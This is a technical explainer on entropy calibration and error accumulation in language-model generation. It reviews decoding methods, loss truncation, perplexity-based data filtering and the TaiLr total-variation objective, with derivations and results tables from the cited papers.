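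Braverman and colleagues give an example that comes close to the worst case. A model generates perfect text, but at each step it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. For a text of 200 tokens, the chance is 0.5% per token, and the probability of reaching the end without switching is

$$0.995^{200}\approx 0.37$$

About 63% of the samples therefore break down. On human text, however, this flaw adds only 0.005 nats per token to the log loss, or about 1 nat for the whole text. Suppose that human text has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token and that random tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary have an entropy of 10.8 nats each. The log loss is then 2.505 nats per token, but the average entropy of the generated text is about 5.6 nats per token.

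If the chance of a token breaking the text were reduced to 0.05%, the share of broken 200-token texts would fall to about 10%, but 40% of 1,024-token texts would still be broken.

### Larger models

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit creative-writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. The researchers used 5,000 examples from each dataset. For each example, they gave the model 128 tokens of the human text and sampled up to 1,024 more.

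The entropy of generated text began close to the log loss on human text, then rose as the generated text grew longer. The log loss at the same positions stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models had a lower log loss, but on the articles and stories their entropy rose about as fast as that of smaller models.

The researchers fitted a power law to measure how model size affects the calibration error, the difference between average entropy and average log loss. An exponent of −0.05 means the error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.05. The table also gives the resulting reduction in error for a model with ten times as many parameters.

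| | Articles and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.05 (11%) | −0.3 (50%) |
| Llama 2 and Pythia | 0.0 (none) | −0.2 (37%) |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | −0.13 (26%) | −0.35 (55%) |

Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers changed the training data, particularly by adding a late stage of training on higher-quality, less varied text. They can't test this because only Pythia's developers published their training details. If Cao and colleagues are right, some of the improvement comes from narrower data rather than from a closer fit to the same data. The newest of these models are from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

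### Why a heavy tail slows improvement

A simplified model of rare tokens may explain the low exponents. Cao and colleagues assume a training corpus of m tokens, drawn independently, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i<sup>α</sup>. Rare tokens make up more of the text when α is smaller. The language model copies the token frequencies of the corpus. It generates normally until it produces a token that occurred only once in training, and from then on it draws from a "derailed" distribution with higher entropy.

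If K tokens occurred exactly once, each makes up 1/m of the corpus, so the chance of derailing at each step is q = K/m. A token is likely to occur about once if its expected count, m times its probability, is close to 1. Leaving out constants, this happens near the rank where

$$\frac{m}{i^{\alpha}}\approx 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\approx m^{1/\alpha}$$

The number of tokens around that rank, say between half and twice it, is also proportional to m<sup>1/α</sup>. Dividing by m gives the chance of derailing:

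$$q=\frac{K}{m}\propto m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

A larger corpus repeats many tokens that had occurred only once, but it also introduces new tokens. When the distribution has a heavy tail, new tokens appear almost fast enough to keep q constant.

| α | Exponent 1/α − 1 | Fall in q with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 54% | 8 times |
| 1.25 | −0.20 | 37% | 32 times |
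| 1.1 | −0.09 | 19% | about 2,000 times |

The chance of having derailed by step t is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>t</sup>, or about qt while this is small. If derailing adds C nats to the entropy, the average entropy at step t is

$$H_t\approx H_0+q\,t\,C$$

Entropy thus rises linearly at first, with a slope proportional to q, and the total excess grows with the square of the text's length.

Cao and colleagues measured α from word frequencies and found about 0.92 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for code. With these values, the formula predicts exponents of 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33, fairly close to the measured ones. The prediction for Wikipedia is unreliable, however, because the probabilities of an infinite vocabulary can't sum to 1 unless α is above 1. The formula also concerns the amount of data, whereas the researchers compared models by number of parameters, so the comparison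 assumes that the two grow together. They say that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

### Wide predictions or errors fed back as input?

These base models are overdispersed over whole texts, whatever the mechanism, because their entropy exceeds their log loss. But their entropy starts close to their log loss, so their next-token predictions on human text can't be much too spread out on average. Ott and colleagues had found the same combination in translation models.

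In the rare-token model, the initial predictions contain no excess spread. The language model produces rare tokens exactly as often as they occur in the corpus, and the problem arises in what it generates after them. However, log loss on human text does not rise with position. Taken literally, this account implies that it should, because human text also contains rare tokens. A likely reason it doesn't is that in human writing, sensible words follow a rare word and make the context familiar again. This correction is missing when the model writes the next words itself.

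Predictions that are too spread out could also start the process. Suppose that smoothing of the kind Hewitt and colleagues describe puts 0.5% of each prediction's probability on random tokens and that, as before, the text has 2.5 nats of entropy and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. On human contexts, this smoothing raises entropy above log loss by only about 0.07 nats, which would be hard to see on a graph of these measurements. But if every random token made the text break down, 63% of samples would break down within 200 tokens. The close match at the start therefore rules out single predictions being much too spread out, but not slightly too spread out.

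The rise in entropy suggests that unfamiliar contexts make a model's predictions broader, as one would expect if the model falls back on what is common in text generally. Feeding its errors back into the context would not by itself raise entropy, because a model that became confidently wrong after a mistake would have falling entropy.

Among excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations, those with the lowest entropy, at 0.07 to 0.8 nats per token, include a numbered list of tropical storms and passages that look copied from the training data. Excerpts near 2.5 nats read well, while those between 4.9 and 7.6 nats are incoherent, though still below the 10.8 nats or more that uniformly random tokens would have. A few badly derailed texts can raise the average entropy as much as a slight decline in the quality of all of them, so the average alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

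Examining the tokens just before samples break down would be a direct test of the cause. If most were words that no writer would use there, the main trigger would be misplaced probability. If most were rare but reasonable words, the main trigger would be contexts the model had learned poorly.

### Lowering entropy and the price in log loss

Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, but it makes predictions on human contexts too confident, which raises log loss. Cao and colleagues found this at temperatures from 0.95 to 0.8. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for models of different sizes, as one would expect if they were similarly miscalibrated.

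Instruction tuning similarly lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended with entropy below their log loss. This explains how chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though their base models accumulate errors. In the Llama 3 models, however, instruction tuning seemed to increase calibration error, and the researchers suspect a problem with the tokenizer's configuration. They measure diversity by log loss on human documents, so a higher loss could partly reflect a change of style rather than less variety.

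The increase in log loss isn't inevitable. Braverman and colleagues proved that one can calibrate a model by applying temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. One raises the probability of every text to a power β and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$Q_\beta(x)=\frac{Q(x)^\beta}{\sum_y Q(y)^\beta}$$

One then chooses the β that gives the lowest log loss on human text. At that point the slope of the log loss with respect to β is zero, which means that

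$$\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)=\sum_x Q_\beta(x)\log Q(x)$$

The adjusted model's log loss and entropy are the same function of these two averages, so they are equal. The adjustment can't have raised log loss, because the options included β = 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

For the spread model of the toy corpus, the best β is about 1.45, which changes the probabilities from 66%, 15% and 19% to about 78%, 9% and 13%. Log loss falls from 1.02 to 0.97 bits and now equals entropy. The typing error still has a probability of 13% instead of 1%, so a calibrated model can be far from accurate.

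For real text, this method would require a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues replace the sum with a prediction of how much entropy will follow each candidate token:

$$Q'(w\mid c)\propto\exp\big\{(1+a)\log Q(w\mid c)-a\,H(\text{rest}\mid c,w)\big\}$$

When the parameter *a* is positive, a token loses probability if it tends to lead to high-entropy text. A rare name that the model can continue from coherently therefore loses less than an equally rare token that leads to incoherent text. Ordinary temperature adjusts both tokens equally. The procedure sets *a* for the last position first and works backward, fitting a predictor of future entropy at each step.

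Cao and colleagues prove that this brings entropy close to log loss without raising log loss, if the predictors are accurate on new text. The running time grows only polynomially, but the method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. Braverman and colleagues had tried a version that requires less computation and looks one step ahead. It lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's long generations by almost 20 points.

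### Why the same model repeats itself and rambles

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each decoder. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They used the same model to compute the perplexities.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
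| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Comparing the perplexity of human writing with that of unmodified samples gives another test of entropy calibration. The logarithms of the two perplexities differ by 0.61 nats per token, so the model's entropy is well above its log loss. The samples were overdispersed and slightly overused rare words. They were no more repetitive than human writing and showed no sign of collapsing into loops.

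The loops under greedy decoding come from a feedback effect. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next repetition, even when the phrase is a random string. Once the loop's next token is the most probable one at every step, greedy decoding can never leave the loop. A sampler would still have an 88% chance of leaving within 20 tokens if the loop's next token had a probability of 0.9 each time.

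Some of this effect may be accurate prediction, since a phrase that has already occurred three times in a row probably belongs to a list, a song or a broken web page. It becomes a problem when the decoder starts loops that the model itself would rarely produce. At the average perplexities in the table, a 200-token greedy passage has a probability of about 10<sup>−35</sup>, and a human passage of the same length about 10<sup>−218</sup>. A given looping passage is therefore far more probable than a given ordinary one, but sampling would almost never produce it because there are so many ordinary passages.

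Repetition under search is therefore not evidence that the model's distribution has collapsed. Search looks for the texts with the highest individual probabilities, but mode collapse depends on how much probability such texts have in total. Beam search with 64 or more candidates even favored ending the text immediately, but this doesn't mean that GPT-2 usually generates empty texts.

Holtzman and colleagues offer another explanation for why human text isn't the most probable text. They argue that people avoid stating the obvious, while models trained to predict one word at a time are "forced to favor the lowest common denominator". The point about people is plausible, but the conclusion about training doesn't follow, because log loss rewards a model for matching how often writers choose a less obvious word. The repetition figures support this, since the loops nearly disappear when the decoding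 method stops searching for the most probable text.

### Why truncation helps, and what it removes

Truncated sampling lowers the chance of an error at each step, which limits how errors accumulate. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, top-p sampling brought the perplexity of generated text close to that of human text. On a measure that combines human ratings and model probabilities to estimate how hard generated text is to distinguish from human text, top-p sampling scored 0.97 and unmodified sampling scored 0.67.

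Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model never underestimates a token's log probability by more than δ, a probability cutoff at 1 − e<sup>−δ</sup> removes every impossible token. The tokens that can occur keep at least e<sup>−δ</sup> of the total probability, which leaves at most 1 − e<sup>−δ</sup> for all the impossible ones combined.

The guarantee holds for a cutoff of 0.001 only if the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than about 0.1%. An error of 10% would require a cutoff near 0.1, which would remove most reasonable words in many contexts. No cutoff can separate good tokens from bad ones when the model ranks them in the wrong order, as GPT-2 XL does for some continuations of "Taylor".

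Truncation also removes text that people write. If it excluded a human writer's next token 3% of the time, a 200-token human text would have a 0.2% chance of containing no excluded tokens. The truncated model gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its log loss on human text is infinite. Holtzman and colleagues had to mix 10% of the original distribution back in before they could score truncated samplers on their combined measure.

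## Loss truncation, or training without the highest-loss examples

Unlike truncated sampling, which removes unlikely tokens during generation, loss truncation drops the training examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) proposed it in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* because log loss makes a model reproduce everything in its corpus, including mistakes.

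### Headlines that add facts

Kang and Hashimoto worked with Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the opening sentence of a news article with its headline. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the opening sentence. For example, one opening sentence was about Microsoft unveiling a new operating system, and the headline added "Thursday". The headline may well have been true, but nothing in the sentence indicates the day. A model that learns to give such headlines a high probability will also add guessed days to headlines for other articles.

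The headlines with added facts had an average log loss of 34.3, summed over the whole headline, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 added facts. By these averages, the 35% of headlines that added facts account for about 47% of the total loss, so a model can lower its loss a good deal by learning what kinds of facts headlines tend to add.

### Pinsker's inequality with some data removed

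Kang and Hashimoto wanted a model whose headlines nobody could tell from human ones, which means a low total variation distance. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a few bad examples can't dominate it as they can dominate log loss. But it is difficult to minimize directly, so they looked for an upper bound that is easier to work with. Pinsker's inequality provides one, with KL in nats:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2\le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$$

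This inequality limits total variation to 0.29 for the spread model of the toy corpus and 0.45 for the narrow model. The true value is 0.18 for both. When KL is 2 nats or more, including when it is infinite, the inequality does not rule out any value of total variation.

Removing part of the data avoids the infinity. Let P<sub>t</sub> be the distribution that remains after removing a fraction c of P. It differs from P by a total variation of at most c, so

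$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,P_t)+\mathrm{TV}(P_t,Q)\le c+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_t,Q)}$$

Squaring this gives a cross term, 2c · TV(P<sub>t</sub>, Q), which is at most 2c. The result is Kang and Hashimoto's bound:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2\le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_t,Q)+2c+c^2$$

If a model produces the two good sentences of the toy corpus in the right proportions but never produces the typing error, its forward KL from the full corpus is infinite, although its total variation distance is only 0.01. With c at 0.01, the new bound on this distance is 0.14, and the version before squaring gives exactly 0.01.

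The bound is less helpful when c is large. The constant 2c + c² exceeds 1 once c is above about 0.41, and it reaches 1.56 at 0.6, the value in the main experiment, which makes the bound uninformative. Even the version before squaring would be informative at 0.6 only if the forward KL from the remaining data were below 0.32 nats per headline. The bound therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results at that setting.

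It also holds for any choice of removed data, so it doesn't determine which data to remove. Ideally, the choice would minimize KL(P<sub>t</sub>, Q), which is the log loss on the remaining data minus the entropy of that data. Checking every subset is infeasible, so Kang and Hashimoto ignore the entropy and drop the examples with the highest log loss.

Ignoring the entropy creates a bias against varied text. Suppose half of all headlines are formulaic, with an entropy of 15 nats, and the other half are varied, with an entropy of 30 nats. A model that fits both perfectly has a forward KL of zero, so it needs no correction. Dropping the half of the headlines with the highest loss would still remove most of the varied ones.

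### How the training works

Training starts with ordinary log loss on all the data, a step Kang and Hashimoto call "hotstarting". It is hard to tell from an untrained model's losses which examples are faulty, and the model can still learn grammar from a headline with an added fact.

The training program then keeps the losses from the last 10,000 examples and uses them to estimate a cutoff that a fraction 1 − c of examples fall below. It updates this estimate every 10,000 examples. In each batch, it sets the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero, so the model learns only from the rest.

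A model that has learned the toy corpus perfectly has a loss of 6.6 bits on the typing error, 2.4 bits on "the cat slept" and 0.3 bits on "the cat sat". With c at 1%, truncation removes the typing error and leaves the other two sentences in their original proportions. With c at 20%, it also removes every instance of "the cat slept", and further training pushes the model toward writing "the cat sat" every time. Because the model no longer learns from an excluded sentence, its loss on that sentence tends to rise, which keeps the sentence excluded.

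### Quality and diversity in the headline experiment

For the main test, Kang and Hashimoto trained an LSTM on Gigaword for 100,000 ordinary updates, then for 100,000 more with truncation at c = 0.6, which by the paper's definition means dropping 60% of the examples. They trained the comparison model for 200,000 ordinary updates.

They measured the results with HUSE, which Holtzman and colleagues had used to compare decoders. Crowd workers rate how typical each headline is, and a classifier uses these ratings and the model's own probabilities to separate human-written headlines from generated ones. The overall score is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. A separate quality score uses only the human ratings. Apart from rounding, the reported diversity scores equal 1 plus the overall score minus the quality score. They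 are lower when the model's probabilities help the classifier find differences that it can't find from the ratings alone.

| Training and decoding | Overall | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation, full sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Log loss, full sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Log loss, top-k sampling (k = 100) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Log loss, top-p sampling (p = 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
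| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The overall score improved by only 0.03, which means that the classifier was right 71% of the time instead of 72.5%. Kang and Hashimoto give no error bars for these scores, but with 312 generated headlines and as many human ones, each overall score would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the improvement could easily be chance. Quality improved more, by 0.12, while diversity fell by 0.10.

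Truncating the training data reduced diversity less than truncating the decoder's choices. Headlines from the truncated model and from top-k sampling of the ordinary model had similar entropy (17.93 and 18.08), but the diversity score was 0.88 for the truncated model and 0.59 for top-k sampling. Top-k sampling rules out any headline containing a word that isn't among the 100 most likely at its position, whereas the truncated model only makes unusual headlines less likely.

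Still, 17.93 is low compared with the log loss on human headlines. An ordinary model's average log loss on the 300 human headlines is about 25.3, which is the average of the two losses weighted by their shares. The truncated model's log loss on them is probably no lower, so its entropy is probably well below its log loss. This would be a sign of narrowness, though we can't tell how much of the gap came from truncation without the ordinary model's entropy.

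### The factuality ratings

Kang and Hashimoto also asked crowd workers how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. Higher ratings are better, and the standard errors are 0.05 or 0.06.

| Source of headlines | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Human writers | 3.63 |
| Log loss, beam search | 3.51 |
| Log loss, top-p sampling (p = 0.4) | 3.42 |
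| Log loss, top-k sampling (k = 2) | 3.29 |
| Log loss, full sampling | 2.96 |

The top rating depends on an added step, rejection sampling, which draws many headlines from the truncated model and picks one at random from the most probable tenth. This lowered the entropy from 17.93 to 3.84. If these figures are in nats, the output went from being about as varied as a uniform choice among 61 million headlines to a uniform choice among 47. Rejection sampling raised the quality score to 0.92, but lowered the diversity score to 0.12 and the overall score to 0.04.

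The paper reports no rating for the truncated model without rejection sampling, or for the ordinary model with it, so the effects of loss truncation and rejection sampling can't be separated. The top-p and top-k settings in the table have about the same entropy as the rejection sampler, which suggests that loss truncation contributed to the high rating. Kang and Hashimoto say the rating is high partly because truncation "biases the model towards learning only the easily predicted" headlines.

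### Imitating noise and inventing text

The headlines that loss truncation tries to remove are part of the Gigaword corpus. A perfect model of that corpus would add facts in about 35% of its headlines, so a model that adds them less often matches the corpus less closely, even if readers prefer its headlines. The gain in quality is therefore evidence that training with log loss makes a model imitate faulty data, not that it makes the model give too much probability to text absent from the data.

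The ordinary model's rating is more relevant to that question. If the model had only reproduced its corpus, its samples should have scored about as well as the human headlines, but they scored 2.96 against 3.63. The model was adding more unsupported information than people do. For an article about floods in southern Africa, one of its samples reported an earthquake. This looks like the blending error, because earthquakes are common in headlines about disasters, but a single example can't establish the cause.

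Dropping 60% of the examples also removes many valid ones. Even if all of the 35% of headlines with added facts were dropped, the other 25 percentage points would have to come from the 65% that added nothing. That is 38% of the valid headlines, and the true share must be higher because some faulty headlines have a low loss. Valid headlines with unusual wording or subjects are the most likely to be dropped, which is consistent with the fall in measured diversity.

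### When the task is to write a story

Headlines can vary only so much because they have to fit their articles. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models Under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested loss truncation on a more open task, writing stories from prompts. They fine-tuned BART-base, a small pretrained model, and sampled with top-p at 0.95. MAUVE, the automatic score of similarity to human text, is reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

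| | Log loss | Loss truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 511 | 384 |
| MAUVE | 56.4 | 45.4 |
| Distinct four-word sequences | 84.3% | 76.5% |
| Repetition rate | 10.3% | 13.4% |

Ji and colleagues dropped only 10% of the examples, the smallest fraction they tried, but the stories still became shorter, less varied and less like human writing.

They blame the shorter stories on the removal of long examples. An example's loss is a sum over its tokens, so length can matter more than quality. An ordinary 800-token story with a loss of 2.5 nats per token has a total loss of 2,000 nats, while a garbled 400-token story at 4 nats per token has only 1,600. Truncation would remove the ordinary story first. However, length doesn't explain why the shorter stories were also more repetitive, since shorter texts are usually less so.

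Ji and colleagues compared loss truncation with their own method, TaiLr, which reduces the weight of individual tokens instead of dropping whole examples. They may therefore have had less reason to tune the older method carefully. In their other tests, loss truncation slightly raised scores, from 34.3 to 34.5 for German–English translation and from 35.7 to 35.9 for Gigaword headlines. Both tests used beam search and scored the output by its overlap with human references, so they would hardly detect a loss of variety.

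### Finding noise more precisely

Later methods try to separate faulty text from text that is merely hard to predict. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) reports that dropping individual high-loss tokens after 5,000 steps of ordinary training made summaries more factual. The summaries used their own wording about as much as before, so the truncation doesn't seem to have made the model copy more from the article.

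Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, use the rest of the model's prediction as well. A correct word can have a low probability because many other words would also fit. For each token, they measure the distance between the prediction Q and a vector with a 1 for the word w that occurred and 0 for every other word v:

$$\text{error norm}=\sqrt{(1-Q(w))^2+\sum_{v\neq w}Q(v)^2}$$

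Suppose the model gave the word that occurred a probability of 1%. The log loss is the same however the remaining 99% is distributed, but the error norm is 0.995 if it is spread evenly over 99 other words and 1.40 if it is all on one word. Dropping tokens with a high error norm therefore removes cases where the model gave a different word a high probability, while keeping cases where many words fit.

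On the 300 Gigaword headlines, the error norm separated unsupported words from the others better than log loss did. Li and colleagues also added untranslated sentences to translation data. When the added noise was half as large as the clean data, ordinary training scored 28.6, loss truncation 29.4 and error norm truncation 32.4. When it was a tenth as large, ordinary training scored 34.9 and both truncation methods scored about 33.

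Truncating by error norm can still remove a minority's usage as if it were noise. A model that has learned only that most people write "elevator" might give that word a probability of 98% in the community where people write "lift". Each "lift" would then have an error norm of about 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.41, so truncation would remove the examples that could correct the model.

One of Li and colleagues' results goes against the idea that truncation narrows a model. They trained GPT-2 Large from scratch on Wikipedia articles for five passes, and loss truncation lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 25.88 to 24.64. If the model had lost much of its coverage, perplexity should have risen. Perhaps dropping the hardest examples kept a large model from memorizing a small corpus, but they didn't test this.

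Flores and Cohan examined five datasets for summarizing or simplifying text in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024). After one pass of training, faulty examples had a higher average loss than clean ones, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. Flores and Cohan therefore ranked examples by the loss on only names, dates, numbers and similar items. The table gives the share of outputs containing at least one such item that the source text didn't support.

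| Dataset | Log loss | Loss truncation | Ranking by names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical abstracts) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

The finer ranking helped on two datasets and was worse than ordinary loss truncation on three. On Cochrane, where it helped most, a score for overlap with human summaries fell from 44.7 under ordinary training to 37.6 with loss truncation and 21.8 with the finer ranking. A summary that leaves out names and numbers can't get them wrong, so some of the apparent gain in accuracy may come from omitting content.

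High loss is a poor sign of error when the error is common. About 93% of the Cochrane training examples contained an unsupported item, in some cases because of a stock sentence giving the date to which the evidence was current. Filtering out unusual examples cannot remove a flaw that nearly every example shares. On XSum, unsupported names and numbers had a lower average loss than supported ones, so loss truncation would tend to keep common errors and drop accurate details that are harder to predict.

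### Filtering pretraining data by loss

Developers of base models can apply the same idea before training by scoring documents with a separate model and keeping only some of them. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, ranked web text by perplexity and trained models with 124 million parameters on the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking. Keeping the lowest part corresponds to loss truncation, but it was never the best choice. Keeping the middle 50% worked best, improving perplexity on unfiltered test text by 0.97% compared with using all the data.

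Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found that which text is best to keep depends on the corpus. They measured the perplexity of text with a 125-million-parameter model, then trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on what they kept. For the Pile, a collection of 22 different kinds of text, keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best, which is the opposite of loss truncation. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on 33 question-answering tasks from 18.6 to 20.7. For Dolma, which comes mostly from web pages, keeping the middle half worked best and raised the score from 19.2 to 19.8.

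Loss-based filtering of pretraining data therefore doesn't have to favor typical text. Keeping the high-perplexity half of the Pile shifts the corpus toward less predictable documents, while keeping the middle of a web corpus removes both the most formulaic pages and the most unusual ones. Neither study measured how varied the models' output was. A base model trained on the middle half could match its filtered corpus exactly and still seem too typical compared with the unfiltered web.

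## Training toward total variation distance

Loss truncation lowers an upper bound on total variation distance by dropping whole examples. Ji and colleagues looked for a loss that instead downweights individual tokens. Total variation, like forward KL, is lowest when the model equals the data distribution, so switching to it should matter only when the fit is imperfect. However, their method, TaiLr, replaces total variation with a quantity that is lowest at a different distribution.

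### From total variation to a trainable loss

The derivation starts from what each objective does with a single training text x. As shown earlier, forward KL divides the gradient of Q(x) by the model's own probability for the text. The gradient of total variation is

$$\begin{cases}-\nabla Q(x)/P(x) & \text{if } Q(x)<P(x)\\ 0 & \text{if } Q(x)\ge P(x)\end{cases}$$

Suppose a typing error makes up 1% of a corpus. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the factor on ∇Q for each copy is 1,000 under KL and 100 under total variation. If the model gives it 2%, the factor under KL is 50, so each copy still raises the error's probability and only the other texts lower it. Under total variation, the copies stop raising the probability once it reaches the true value of 1%.

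Nobody can compute the total variation gradient for real text, because it requires the true probability P(x) of a whole text. Ji and colleagues get around this in three steps. They first replace the distance between whole texts with a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{TV}(P_t,Q_t)\Big]$$

Here P<sub>t</sub> and Q<sub>t</sub> are the true and predicted distributions of the next token at position t of a real text y. For the spread model of the toy corpus, the sum is 0.187 and the true distance is 0.18. The bound is looser for long texts. With an average distance of 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 at 100 tokens and is uninformative from there on, because total variation distance is never more than 1.

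The second step deals with the unknown P<sub>t</sub>. The corpus shows only which token w came next, so they substitute a "one-hot" distribution, which gives w a probability of 1. Its distance from the model's prediction is 1 − Q(w). Averaged over the tokens that could have come next, this gives another upper bound:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,Q_t)\le 1-\sum_w P(w)\,Q(w)$$

The bound and the true distance have different minima, although Ji and colleagues write that minimizing the bound leads to minimizing the distance. On the question that 70% of authors answer one way and 30% the other, a model that matches the authors has a true distance of 0 but a bound of 0.42. For a model that always gives the common answer, both are 0.30. Lowering the bound therefore moves the model away from the data and toward the majority answer. The bound is the improper scoring rule from the discussion of log loss.

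The paper's concern about the one-hot distribution is different. A single observed token is a noisy substitute for P<sub>t</sub> when many tokens could have followed. The third step reduces the noise by mixing the observed token with the model's own prediction:

$$\hat P=\gamma\cdot\text{one-hot}(w)+(1-\gamma)\,Q$$

At γ = 1 the substitute is the observed token alone, and near γ = 0 it is almost the model's own prediction. A smaller γ gives less noise but more bias, and the bias shrinks as the model improves. With the substitute held fixed while the gradient is computed, only the observed token contributes, and the loss becomes

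$$\text{TaiLr loss}=-\frac{Q(w)}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,Q(w)}\,\log Q(w)$$

Training treats the fraction as a constant weight on the ordinary log loss. At γ = 0 the weight is always 1. At γ = 0.1, a token the model gives a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and a token it gives 0.001 has a weight of 0.01. An untrained model gives every token a low probability, so the researchers also set a minimum weight, usually 0.2 or 0.3.

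The most useful feature of the exact total variation gradient is that it stops raising a token's probability once that probability is high enough. TaiLr's weight lacks this feature. Because it doesn't depend on P, it only grows as the model becomes more confident, so a token that the model already overestimates gets close to full weight.

### Where the loss has its minimum

Ji and colleagues don't work out which prediction has the lowest TaiLr loss, so the following calculation is not theirs. It assumes a model that can set every probability freely and leaves out the minimum weight. The TaiLr gradient is the same as the gradient of

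$$-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,Q(w)\big)$$

Averaging this over the data, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, makes γ + (1 − γ)Q(w) proportional to P(w). If all V tokens keep some probability, the optimum is

$$Q(w)=\frac{P(w)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma V)-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

For three tokens with true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and γ at 0.1, the formula gives about 68.9%, 28.9% and 2.2%. The rarest token loses more than three quarters of its probability, and only the most common token gains any. If the formula gives a token a negative value, its probability at the optimum is zero. At γ = 1, the most common token has all the probability.

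Removing uniform smoothing from the data distribution gives the same optimum. Mixing 75% of the result above with 25% of a uniform distribution gives back 60%, 30% and 10%. TaiLr could therefore correct a model whose errors resemble the near-uniform smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues assume, if γ happened to match the amount of smoothing. Without such errors, it makes the model too concentrated.

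The next table adds the minimum weight and uses the settings that worked best in each of the paper's tasks. The common token has a true probability of 70%. The other 30% belongs either to one alternative or to thirty alternatives with 1% each.

| Task | γ | Minimum weight | Common token, one alternative | Common token, thirty alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
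| Translation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 74.4% | 88.5% |
| Headlines | 0.8 | 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.6% |

At the translation setting, many rare alternatives lose far more probability than one fairly common alternative does. Without the minimum weight, the headline setting would give the common token 100% of the probability in both cases.

### A test on artificial captions

Like LeBrun and colleagues, Ji and colleagues tested their method on an artificial language. They trained a small LSTM on photo captions and used it to generate 10,000 training sentences. They then trained two student models with the same architecture on these sentences, one with log loss and one with TaiLr. Self-BLEU measures how much the sentences in a set share sequences of up to four words, so a higher score means less variety.

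| | Perplexity of samples under the source | Perplexity on held-out sentences | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | | | 30.83 |
| Log loss | 31.64 | 22.64 | 33.27 |
| TaiLr | 26.91 | 22.42 | 28.91 |

By the same reasoning as in Cha and Cho's test, the language's own sentences have a perplexity of at most 22.42 under the source. The log-loss student's samples were therefore less probable than those sentences by at least 0.34 nats per token, and the TaiLr student's samples by at least 0.18. Both students produced too much improbable text, but the TaiLr student produced less of it and covered held-out sentences at least as well.

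The researchers also damaged 20,000 real sentences over 30 rounds by repeating a token, deleting the last token or substituting a random one. The log-loss student overestimated the probability of badly damaged sentences, as in LeBrun and colleagues' experiment, and the TaiLr student overestimated it less. The researchers then took each sentence's largest overestimate across the rounds. The average of these grew with sentence length for the log-loss student but stayed nearly constant for the TaiLr student.

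A third measurement, of how errors build up during generation, compared a student's next-token error on text it had written with its error on text from the language. After 15 tokens, the log-loss student's error was 40.1% higher on its own text than on text from the language, and the TaiLr student's was 8.6% higher.

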